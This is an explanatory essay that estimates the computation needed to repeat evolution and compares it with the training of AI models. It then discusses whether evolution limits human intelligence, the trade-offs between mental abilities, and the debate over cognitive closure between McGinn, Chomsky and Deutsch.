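The argument from evolutionary algorithms also requires an estimate of the computing power needed to repeat evolution. Shulman and Bostrom start with the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago, because engineers with electricity and computers don't need to evolve cells. They then estimate how many neurons a simulation would have to include. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10²⁵.

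To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life. That would take as much work as simulating 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed. The table shows the speed needed for several kinds of simulation in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) done each second.

| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOP/s for each neuron | FLOP/s for the whole simulation |
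|---|---|---|
| In groups, not one by one | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| As very simple units | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| With realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| As many connected compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with the table, but the lower end is a thousand times lower than their own figures for neurons imply. Over a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, their published range comes to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Correcting the lower end raises it to about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

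This is far beyond what computers can do. When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, supercomputers would take about a century to reach 10³¹ FLOP/s, 120 years to reach 10³⁴ and 190 years to reach 10⁴⁴. Present chip designs could not reach these speeds. Even if they achieved the maximum efficiency in Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a computer doing 10³⁴ low-precision operations a second would use about 2 × 10¹⁸ watts, more than ten times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

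An engineer could avoid much of this work. Most natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as defences against parasites, and mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. Repeating evolution might already be feasible with a reduction of 25 orders of magnitude, but it would be hopeless with a reduction of 5.

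Starting later would also save computation. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* discusses how to choose when in the history of life to start a digital version of evolution. Before farming, there were fewer than 10⁷ people, who together had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons, less than one ten-millionth of the total that Shulman and Bostrom assume. Simulating 10¹⁸ neurons for the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees would take about 2 × 10³² FLOP, using the table's lowest estimate of the computation needed per neuron. But somebody would first have to design a creature with the brain of an ape.

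The estimate is too low in other respects. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and a world for them to live in. Simple artificial worlds might be enough, and might even work better than nature if their designers rewarded reasoning directly. If the world had to be accurate down to its molecules, simulating it would take far more computation than is feasible. The estimate also assumes that evolution would succeed at the first attempt. If it succeeds on only one planet in a million, engineers should expect to need about a million attempts.

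In her 2020 forecast of AI progress, Ajeya Cotra used a similar figure, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, as an upper bound on the computation needed to train an AI that would transform the world. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that her overall forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by about 2052. The part based on evolution did not reach 50 per cent until about 2090. Cotra was right to treat the figure as an upper bound, because it describes one method that requires a huge amount of computation, and engineers can look for methods that require less.

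### What the gap shows

Companies train AI models with far less computation than this. One of the largest published estimates is Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Developers seldom publish such figures, so newer models may well have used more. The lowest published figure for repeating evolution is 600 billion times as large as the Grok 4 estimate, the corrected lowest figure is 600 trillion times as large, and the highest is about 6 × 10²⁴ times as large.

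Training an AI model is closer in scale to the computation of a single human life than to that of evolution. If a brain does between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, it does between 6 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²⁶ in its first 20 years. But that leaves out the computation it took to evolve the brain.

Models trained with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation already write programs and solve research-level problems in mathematics, so machines can gain those abilities without repeating evolution. If other parts of human intelligence did require repeating it, the computation needed would put machines with those parts out of reach for a very long time.

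Part of the saving comes from how the models learn. Training adjusts a model directly to reduce its errors, whereas natural selection only favours organisms that leave more descendants. Similarly, in Valiant's model of evolution as a form of learning, a learner that sees individual examples can find rules that selection can't.

The rest of the saving comes from the models' training data, most of which is text written by people, whose brains evolved and whose languages, notations and methods took thousands of years to develop. A model that learns to continue a mathematical proof benefits from all that work without repeating it. Comparing its training with evolution is therefore a little like comparing the effort of reading an encyclopedia with the effort of discovering everything in it.

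The success of these models is poor evidence about how hard it is to produce intelligence from nothing. It doesn't show that evolution needed little luck, so it barely supports premise 2. But it does give engineers another way to reach the conclusion, because they don't have to start from nothing. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, engineers there can study living brains and learn from libraries.

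How far a machine can get this way depends on how much of human intelligence people have recorded. Proofs and programs are almost entirely written down, but hardly anyone writes down how to keep one's balance on ice, or how to tell from a friend's voice that something is wrong. To learn these skills, a machine might need other data, such as video or experience with a robot body, and perhaps much more computation. A machine can also learn without human examples when its results are easy to check. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and became better than any person by playing against itself. Most human work has no test of success as simple as winning a game.

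People rely on human text as machines do, so this reliance is not a limit peculiar to machines. A gifted child who grew up without language, teachers or books would not discover calculus, even though the same evolution produced the child's brain and Newton's.

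## What an evolved origin implies about the limits of human thought

Natural selection produced a brain that could discover calculus, but it did not select for that ability. It favours inherited traits that lead to more surviving descendants, so intelligence spreads only when it helps reproduction more than it hinders it. For example, bats that hunt in open spaces, where navigation is easy, have relatively small brains. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, infers that evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of possible mental programs, because it kept only those that helped animals leave descendants.

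People conclude from this history that human intelligence is probably not the best possible, so machines have room to surpass it. A more radical conclusion is that a brain that evolved for survival may be unable to grasp some truths, however long it tries.

### Why selection may have left room for improvement

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) put a question to anyone who hopes to improve on an evolved trait: if the change would be an improvement, why haven't people evolved that way already? They wrote about changes to human bodies and brains, but the question applies equally to machines meant to outdo brains. They accept three kinds of answer:

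- **Conditions have changed.** A trait that suited people's ancestors may not suit people now.
- **Evolution's aims differ from ours.** Selection may have rejected a trait that people would value.
- **Some designs were out of evolution's reach.** Engineers have materials and methods that evolution lacked.

The clearest change in conditions is in the supply of food, since a brain that needs more energy is no longer a danger to people with plenty to eat. Hard thinking lowers blood glucose by about 5 per cent, and raising blood glucose improves performance on demanding tasks. A change that gave the brain more energy might therefore be useful now, though it might once have been harmful.

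People also use their brains for different work than their ancestors did. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and hunter-gatherers seldom needed to count beyond five or ten. Noticing every rustle in the grass once helped people avoid predators, but the same alertness makes it harder to finish a tax return.

Natural selection can remove traits that people value. If a mutation made people so good at mathematics that they spent their youth proving theorems and had fewer children, selection would remove it, even though those people might be very glad to have it. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that when nobody can think of any way a change would have reduced the number of descendants, it may have a harmful effect that nobody has noticed, such as a serious disease. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) acknowledges that attempts to improve complex evolved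 systems often fail or backfire.

Evolution couldn't produce some designs because of the materials available. Cells build with proteins in water, so no animal could have evolved silicon chips to help its neurons. Other designs were ruled out because natural selection has no foresight. The human appendix easily becomes infected, and people might be better off without one, but selection can't gradually shrink it away because a smaller appendix is infected more often than a large one. A designer who knows the goal can make several changes at once.

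Useful mutations can also take a long time to spread. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. (They call the mutation recessive, but their figure fits one that helps everyone who carries it. A recessive mutation helps only people with two copies, so it would spread far more slowly at first.) *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old, so many slightly useful mutations may still be rare.

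The first two answers mostly suggest modest adjustments to brains. The third matters more for machines, because it allows for designs that no brain could have. But Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution here too, since evolution has often done with simple means what engineers can't do with advanced ones. None of the three answers indicates how much better than a human brain a mind could be.

### What more intelligence might cost

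In 1999 Tang and colleagues gave mice better memories by making their brains produce more of one kind of receptor. Evolution seems well able to produce such a simple change, yet researchers know of no wild mice that have it. A likely explanation is that a better memory puts the mouse at a disadvantage in some other way.

Even for a single task, an ability such as persistence can have a best level. Suppose someone is picking berries from bushes five minutes' walk apart. The berries get harder to find as a bush empties, so after *t* minutes at a bush the person has picked a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of its berries.

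| Minutes at each bush | Share of its berries picked | Bushfuls per minute, including the walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.075 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.104 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.067 |

The best time to leave is after about 2.9 minutes, when the rate of picking has fallen to the average rate for the whole trip. Someone who is easily distracted leaves too soon, and someone with perfect concentration stays too long. Many mental tasks similarly require a person to decide when to give up on one approach and try another.

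This may explain why drugs that improve concentration don't help everyone. Randall, Shneerson and File (2005) found that modafinil, which keeps people awake and alert, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. Farah and colleagues (2009) found that amphetamine helped people who were bad at finding a word that linked several others, but made people who were good at it worse.

One ability can also interfere with another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces because every change of expression made a face look different to him. People with a large working memory, which holds what someone is thinking about, often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. Some people with extraordinary skill at one thing, such as calculating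 dates, are poor at most others.

These cases show that gains in intelligence can have drawbacks, but not that every gain does. Shereshevskii was only one man, and ignoring a conversation is often the right thing to do. A more controversial example is the proposal by Cochran, Hardy and Harpending (2006) that certain inherited diseases are common among Ashkenazi Jews because the genes that cause them also raised intelligence. The evidence is circumstantial, and such diseases can also become common by chance when a population descends from a few people.

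A simple model shows why selection might favor a compromise. Suppose a brain divides 100 units of energy between memory and abstract thought, and its performance at each is the square root of the energy it gets. An equal split gives a total performance of 14.14. Moving ten units to memory improves memory by 0.67 but reduces abstract thought by 0.75, so the total falls. If selection has already produced the best split, shifting energy to improve one ability always worsens the other by more.

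But the model assumes a fixed supply of energy and gives both abilities equal importance. With 120 units, the brain could give 60 to each ability and reach a total of 15.49. Someone who cared twice as much about memory would want a different split. So a trade-off that limited evolution may not limit an engineer who has more energy or different aims.

A machine can also avoid some trade-offs by keeping abilities in separate programs. Tooby says that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others", but he thinks a mind can become more intelligent by combining many such programs, provided it can tell when to use each.

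### Whether humans are barely intelligent enough for civilization

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilization, and that they filled that role because they got there first, not because they were ideally suited to it.

A child who tries every day to reach a biscuit tin on a high shelf will be barely tall enough on the day she succeeds. Similarly, if human ancestors slowly became more intelligent and built a civilization as soon as they could, their intelligence must have been close to the minimum needed to do so. The few thousand years since then would have left little time for it to rise much further.

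If something other than a lack of intelligence delayed farming, the intelligence of the first farmers does not show the minimum that farming requires. People with brains much like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed. Farming then began separately in several parts of the world, within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. This suggests that people had to wait for a better climate, larger populations or more accumulated knowledge, and may have been intelligent enough to farm long before they did.

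It is also unclear whether starting a civilization depends on a species' average intelligence or on that of its best inventors. *Self-improving AI*, by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007), points out that only about 1 per cent of people become scientists or engineers, and suggests that our ancestors didn't need everyone to innovate either. A species of lower average intelligence might start a civilization if its best inventors were good enough and everyone else could copy them.

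In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, James Miles appears to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that language let people form large groups held together by culture rather than family ties, and that natural selection then had nothing left to act on, so it stopped making people more intelligent. He expects the same to happen to every intelligent species, and concludes that no natural species in the universe will ever be more intelligent than humans.

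Culture doesn't end natural selection, however. After people began keeping cattle, genes for digesting milk in adulthood spread through several populations. Bostrom and Sandberg report that people with higher IQs have fewer children in many modern societies. If that continued, it would also be a form of selection, though not towards intelligence. If Miles were right that evolution stops as soon as culture begins, human intelligence would have stopped at the lowest level that allows culture. That would support Bostrom's claim, but it would set no limit for machines, which engineers can go on improving.

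Even if humans have only the minimum intelligence needed for civilization, that minimum could be close to the highest intelligence possible. Evidence about the upper limit has to come from elsewhere, such as the physical constraints on brains and what machines can already do.

### The argument that some truths are closed to people

A mind might be unable to grasp certain truths even if every ability it has could be improved. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls this cognitive closure. A kind of mind is closed to some feature of the world if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that feature. He observes that monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats cannot, and humans things that monkeys cannot.

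McGinn, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky have all argued that people are closed to something. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An animal's mind is a biological organ with a particular structure.
2. Because of this structure, the animal can never grasp certain truths. A monkey can't understand electrons, for example.
3. The human mind is also a biological organ with a particular structure.
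4. So people can never grasp certain truths either.

Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people may solve, from mysteries, which they never will. He considers the existence of such limits a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. Fodor argues, without relying on biology, that every finite mind has some built-in structure, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that natural selection disfavors waste, and that the brainpower to understand the whole universe would have been wasteful for our ancestors, who didn't need it.

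McGinn's main example is how brains produce consciousness. Fodor's review in the London Review of Books, *Too hard for our kind of mind*, summarizes his case as saying that people are either not smart enough for the problem or "smart in the wrong way". Fodor thought these might be the same, but the difference matters for machines. A faster brain of the same kind might solve the problem if people are just not smart enough, but if they are smart in the wrong way, only a mind with a different design could.

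Closure is a strong claim. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) sets three conditions for it. The obstacle must lie in the mind itself, so our inability to see galaxies whose light hasn't reached us doesn't count. It must hold in principle, not just because people lack time or money. And it must be complete, so that people can never arrive at a true theory of the thing in question.

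Few people would deny that minds have a biological structure or that monkeys will never understand electrons, but the inference from other animals' limits to ours is doubtful. An adding machine and a universal computer are both finite machines with a fixed structure, yet the adding machine can only add, however long it runs, while the computer can run any program that fits in its memory. A structure can therefore make a device general as well as limit it, and the human mind might differ from a monkey's in a similar way. Pinker's point about thrift doesn't exclude this, because a general ability can be a by-product of a useful one, just as hands that evolved for gripping can also play the piano.

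Daniel Dennett objects that the monkey is a bad comparison, because a monkey can't understand the question of what an electron is, so the question doesn't puzzle it, whereas people can at least ask how brains produce consciousness. *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure* (2016) replies that the comparison survives if we distinguish closure that involves language from closure that doesn't. Being able to ask a question also doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer. If people are closed to some truths as completely as monkeys are closed to electrons, those truths won't puzzle them either.

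### Having a theory and picturing what it describes

McGinn supports his claim about consciousness by describing how bewildering the subject is. Vlerick and Boudry reply that he confuses having a true theory with finding it intuitively understandable.

Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, or tesseract, the way they can picture a die, for example, but people can still work out how many corners and edges it has. Two copies of a square make a cube when each corner is joined to its twin. A square has 4 corners and 4 edges, so a cube has 2 × 4 = 8 corners and 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 edges. Joining two cubes in the same way gives a tesseract with 2 × 8 = 16 corners and 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges.

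Physics has many theories that are accurate but don't feel satisfying. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, although Feynman said that nobody understands it. So people may find a true explanation of consciousness even if they never find one that feels satisfying.

Rees, who suspects that parts of reality are beyond human brains, doubts that this is enough. He wrote in Prospect that computing something is not the same as having an "insightful comprehension" of it. He is right that something would be missing, because intuition helps physicists guess what to try next. A mind that found quantum mechanics as natural as throwing a ball might therefore discover more. But if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a theory that gives correct predictions provides most of what people need, even if they can't picture what it describes.

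A machine might also describe the world in a way that no person could follow. Vlerick (2017) points out in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* that this would not make people closed to what the machine described, because they might describe the same thing in another way.

### Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything explicable

Deutsch, the physicist who proposed the physical Church-Turing thesis in its quantum form, rejects closure altogether. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. His argument runs roughly like this:

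1. With enough time and memory, people can carry out any computation.
2. The thinking of any other mind, natural or artificial, is also a computation.
3. So people could carry out whatever thinking that mind does.
4. Its only possible advantages are speed and memory, and people can get more of both from their own technology.

He thinks the idea that some truths will always be beyond human understanding is no better than belief in the supernatural, since both put part of the world beyond explanation.

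Deutsch's argument partly resembles Hassabis's reply to LeCun, that brains are approximately Turing machines. But Deutsch makes a claim about understanding, which may take more than carrying out a computation.

### A rat and a person in a prime-number maze

Chomsky has often used the example of a rat in a maze where the correct route depends on prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and 1. The rat has to turn right at junctions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, and left at all the others. Rats can learn simple patterns, such as turning right at every other junction, but Chomsky says they can't learn this one. A rat might memorize the turns in a short maze, but it would fail when someone added more junctions because it hadn't learned the rule.

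Neither more time nor paper would help the rat. A person who knows the rule can find the correct turn at junction 1,000,003 by dividing that number by every whole number from 2 to 1,000. None divides it exactly, so it is prime and the person turns right. The calculation takes a few hours and doesn't require a good memory.

This example supports both sides up to a point. The rat cannot grasp the rule, as McGinn's argument requires. But the person, unlike the rat, can use time and paper to go beyond what a brain can do unaided, which fits Deutsch's view that humans have crossed a threshold. The two sides disagree about whether there are thresholds that humans haven't crossed.

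A person without the right culture would fail in a long prime-number maze, just as the rat does. Someone who lived 40,000 years ago, for example, perhaps had no words for large numbers. Yet that person's brain was much like ours, and a child born then could presumably have learned about primes in a modern school. So failing at a task, even for a whole lifetime, is not enough to show closure.

Suppose that a machine understands some truth that seems to be closed to people. In principle, a person with unlimited paper and time could carry out the machine's program by hand and produce every answer that the machine can. If the machine does 10¹⁵ operations a second and the person does one, each second of the machine's computation would take the person about 32 million years.

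A person who worked through the machine's program might produce a page of symbols that meant nothing to them. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for replying to Chinese messages. The replies make sense to Chinese readers but not to him. The third step of Deutsch's argument can therefore be true without people gaining the machine's understanding.

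Deutsch could answer that the person can study the pages and learn the ideas behind them, as students do with a proof they can check but don't yet understand. This works only if every idea can be divided into parts small enough for a human mind to grasp and put together. Nobody has proved that all ideas can be divided this way, or given a clear example of one that can't. Anyone who tried to give an example would have to describe an idea that people can't grasp.

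Hall also asks whether a mind can reach a level at which it can go on learning without limit. He notes that many people seem to reach a point in mathematics, music or economics beyond which they can't progress, while others, such as Leibniz and von Neumann, could learn almost anything. He suggests that the average person may be just below this level, but he thinks the scientific community as a whole has reached it, because science isn't limited by one person's memory or lifespan. Students now routinely learn ideas that only Newton or Leibniz could discover, so what a person can discover alone is a poor guide to what they can understand.

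### Tools, writing and other people

*The end of science?*, by Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), develops the point about science into a general reply to closure. They argue that McGinn and his allies consider a single unaided brain, but hardly any serious thinking works that way. Instruments turn ultraviolet light and gravitational waves into something people can see. Writing stores more than anyone can remember. Mathematical models run on computers let scientists study the climate, which nobody could work out in their head. Probably no individual understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson, but the physicists collectively do.

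Even intuition can grow to accept ideas that people once found absurd, such as that the Earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space. Physicists make new ideas easier to grasp by comparing them with familiar ones, and can then use the new ideas in further comparisons. Newton explained how planets orbit the Sun by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain, and Rutherford later used the planets to explain the atom. The comparison with planets is wrong in important ways, but students still use it as a first step.

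Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that humans had evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and so would never understand curved space or quantum mechanics. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human brains have hardly changed since. Boudry and colleagues compare the end of science to getting stuck in a swamp rather than hitting a wall, because they think people are more likely to find science getting steadily harder than to meet a sudden barrier.

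They also argue that those who believe in closure bear the burden of proof and would have to show that no combination of tools, including ones not yet invented, could ever help. McGinn would need to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that human minds are unsuited to understanding it, and such knowledge is hard to reconcile with his claim that it is beyond us.

These arguments are effective against anyone who claims to have identified a particular truth that people will never grasp, but less so against the claim that such truths exist. The history of science is a biased sample because it includes only questions that people managed to ask. Truths that people can't even form a question about would not appear among science's failures, so its past success would look equally impressive whether or not they exist. Boudry and colleagues themselves accept that some parts of reality may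 never be fully understood.

Collaboration also works best on problems that people can divide, as when a thousand physicists each understand one part of a detector. If understanding some truth required holding a million connected facts in a single mind, a million people who each knew one fact would not understand it. Writing and computers might help, but if a computer connects the facts, it is hard to say whether people understand the result or only the computer does.

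### What each view implies for machines

The views lead to different comparisons between people and machines.

| View | Limits on people | Limits on machines |
|---|---|---|
| The design of the human brain closes it to some truths (McGinn, Chomsky) | Some truths, permanently | A machine of another design might grasp those truths |
| Every finite mind is closed to some truths (Fodor) | Some truths, permanently | Some truths, though perhaps different ones |
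| People can understand anything explicable (Deutsch) | Speed and memory | Speed and memory |
| Tools extend thought at a rising cost (Boudry and colleagues) | Probably cost, with no fixed barrier | Probably cost, which may be lower |

If McGinn and Chomsky are right, people have a limit in principle that some machines might lack, which is the reverse of what Lucas claimed. Tooby thinks engineers could build minds that worked on principles not found in any evolved mind, and that noticed relationships nobody has perceived. Closure wouldn't stop people from building such a mind, because a designer doesn't have to understand everything the design will do. Programmers have written chess programs that find moves they would never have thought of, and evolution produced people through a process that involves no understanding.

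How much this would matter for intelligence depends on which truths are closed to humans. A machine that understood why brains are conscious might be no better than people at curing diseases or running a company. Understanding a closed truth about physics could make far more difference if it led to new materials or sources of energy.

If Deutsch is right, neither people nor machines have an advantage in kind, but machines could still be far faster. Hall calculates that a program with ordinary human ability, running at 1,000 times human speed, could produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. People might be able to understand everything it discovered and still never catch up. So Rees could be right that machines will outthink people even if he is wrong to suggest that some truths are beyond human brains.

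People could benefit from a machine's discovery without understanding it. In Prospect, Rees gives the example of a machine that finds a recipe for a room-temperature superconductor, which scientists have sought for decades. Researchers could make the material and measure its resistance. If Deutsch is right, people could eventually also learn why the recipe works. They could still use the material if the explanation is beyond human understanding.
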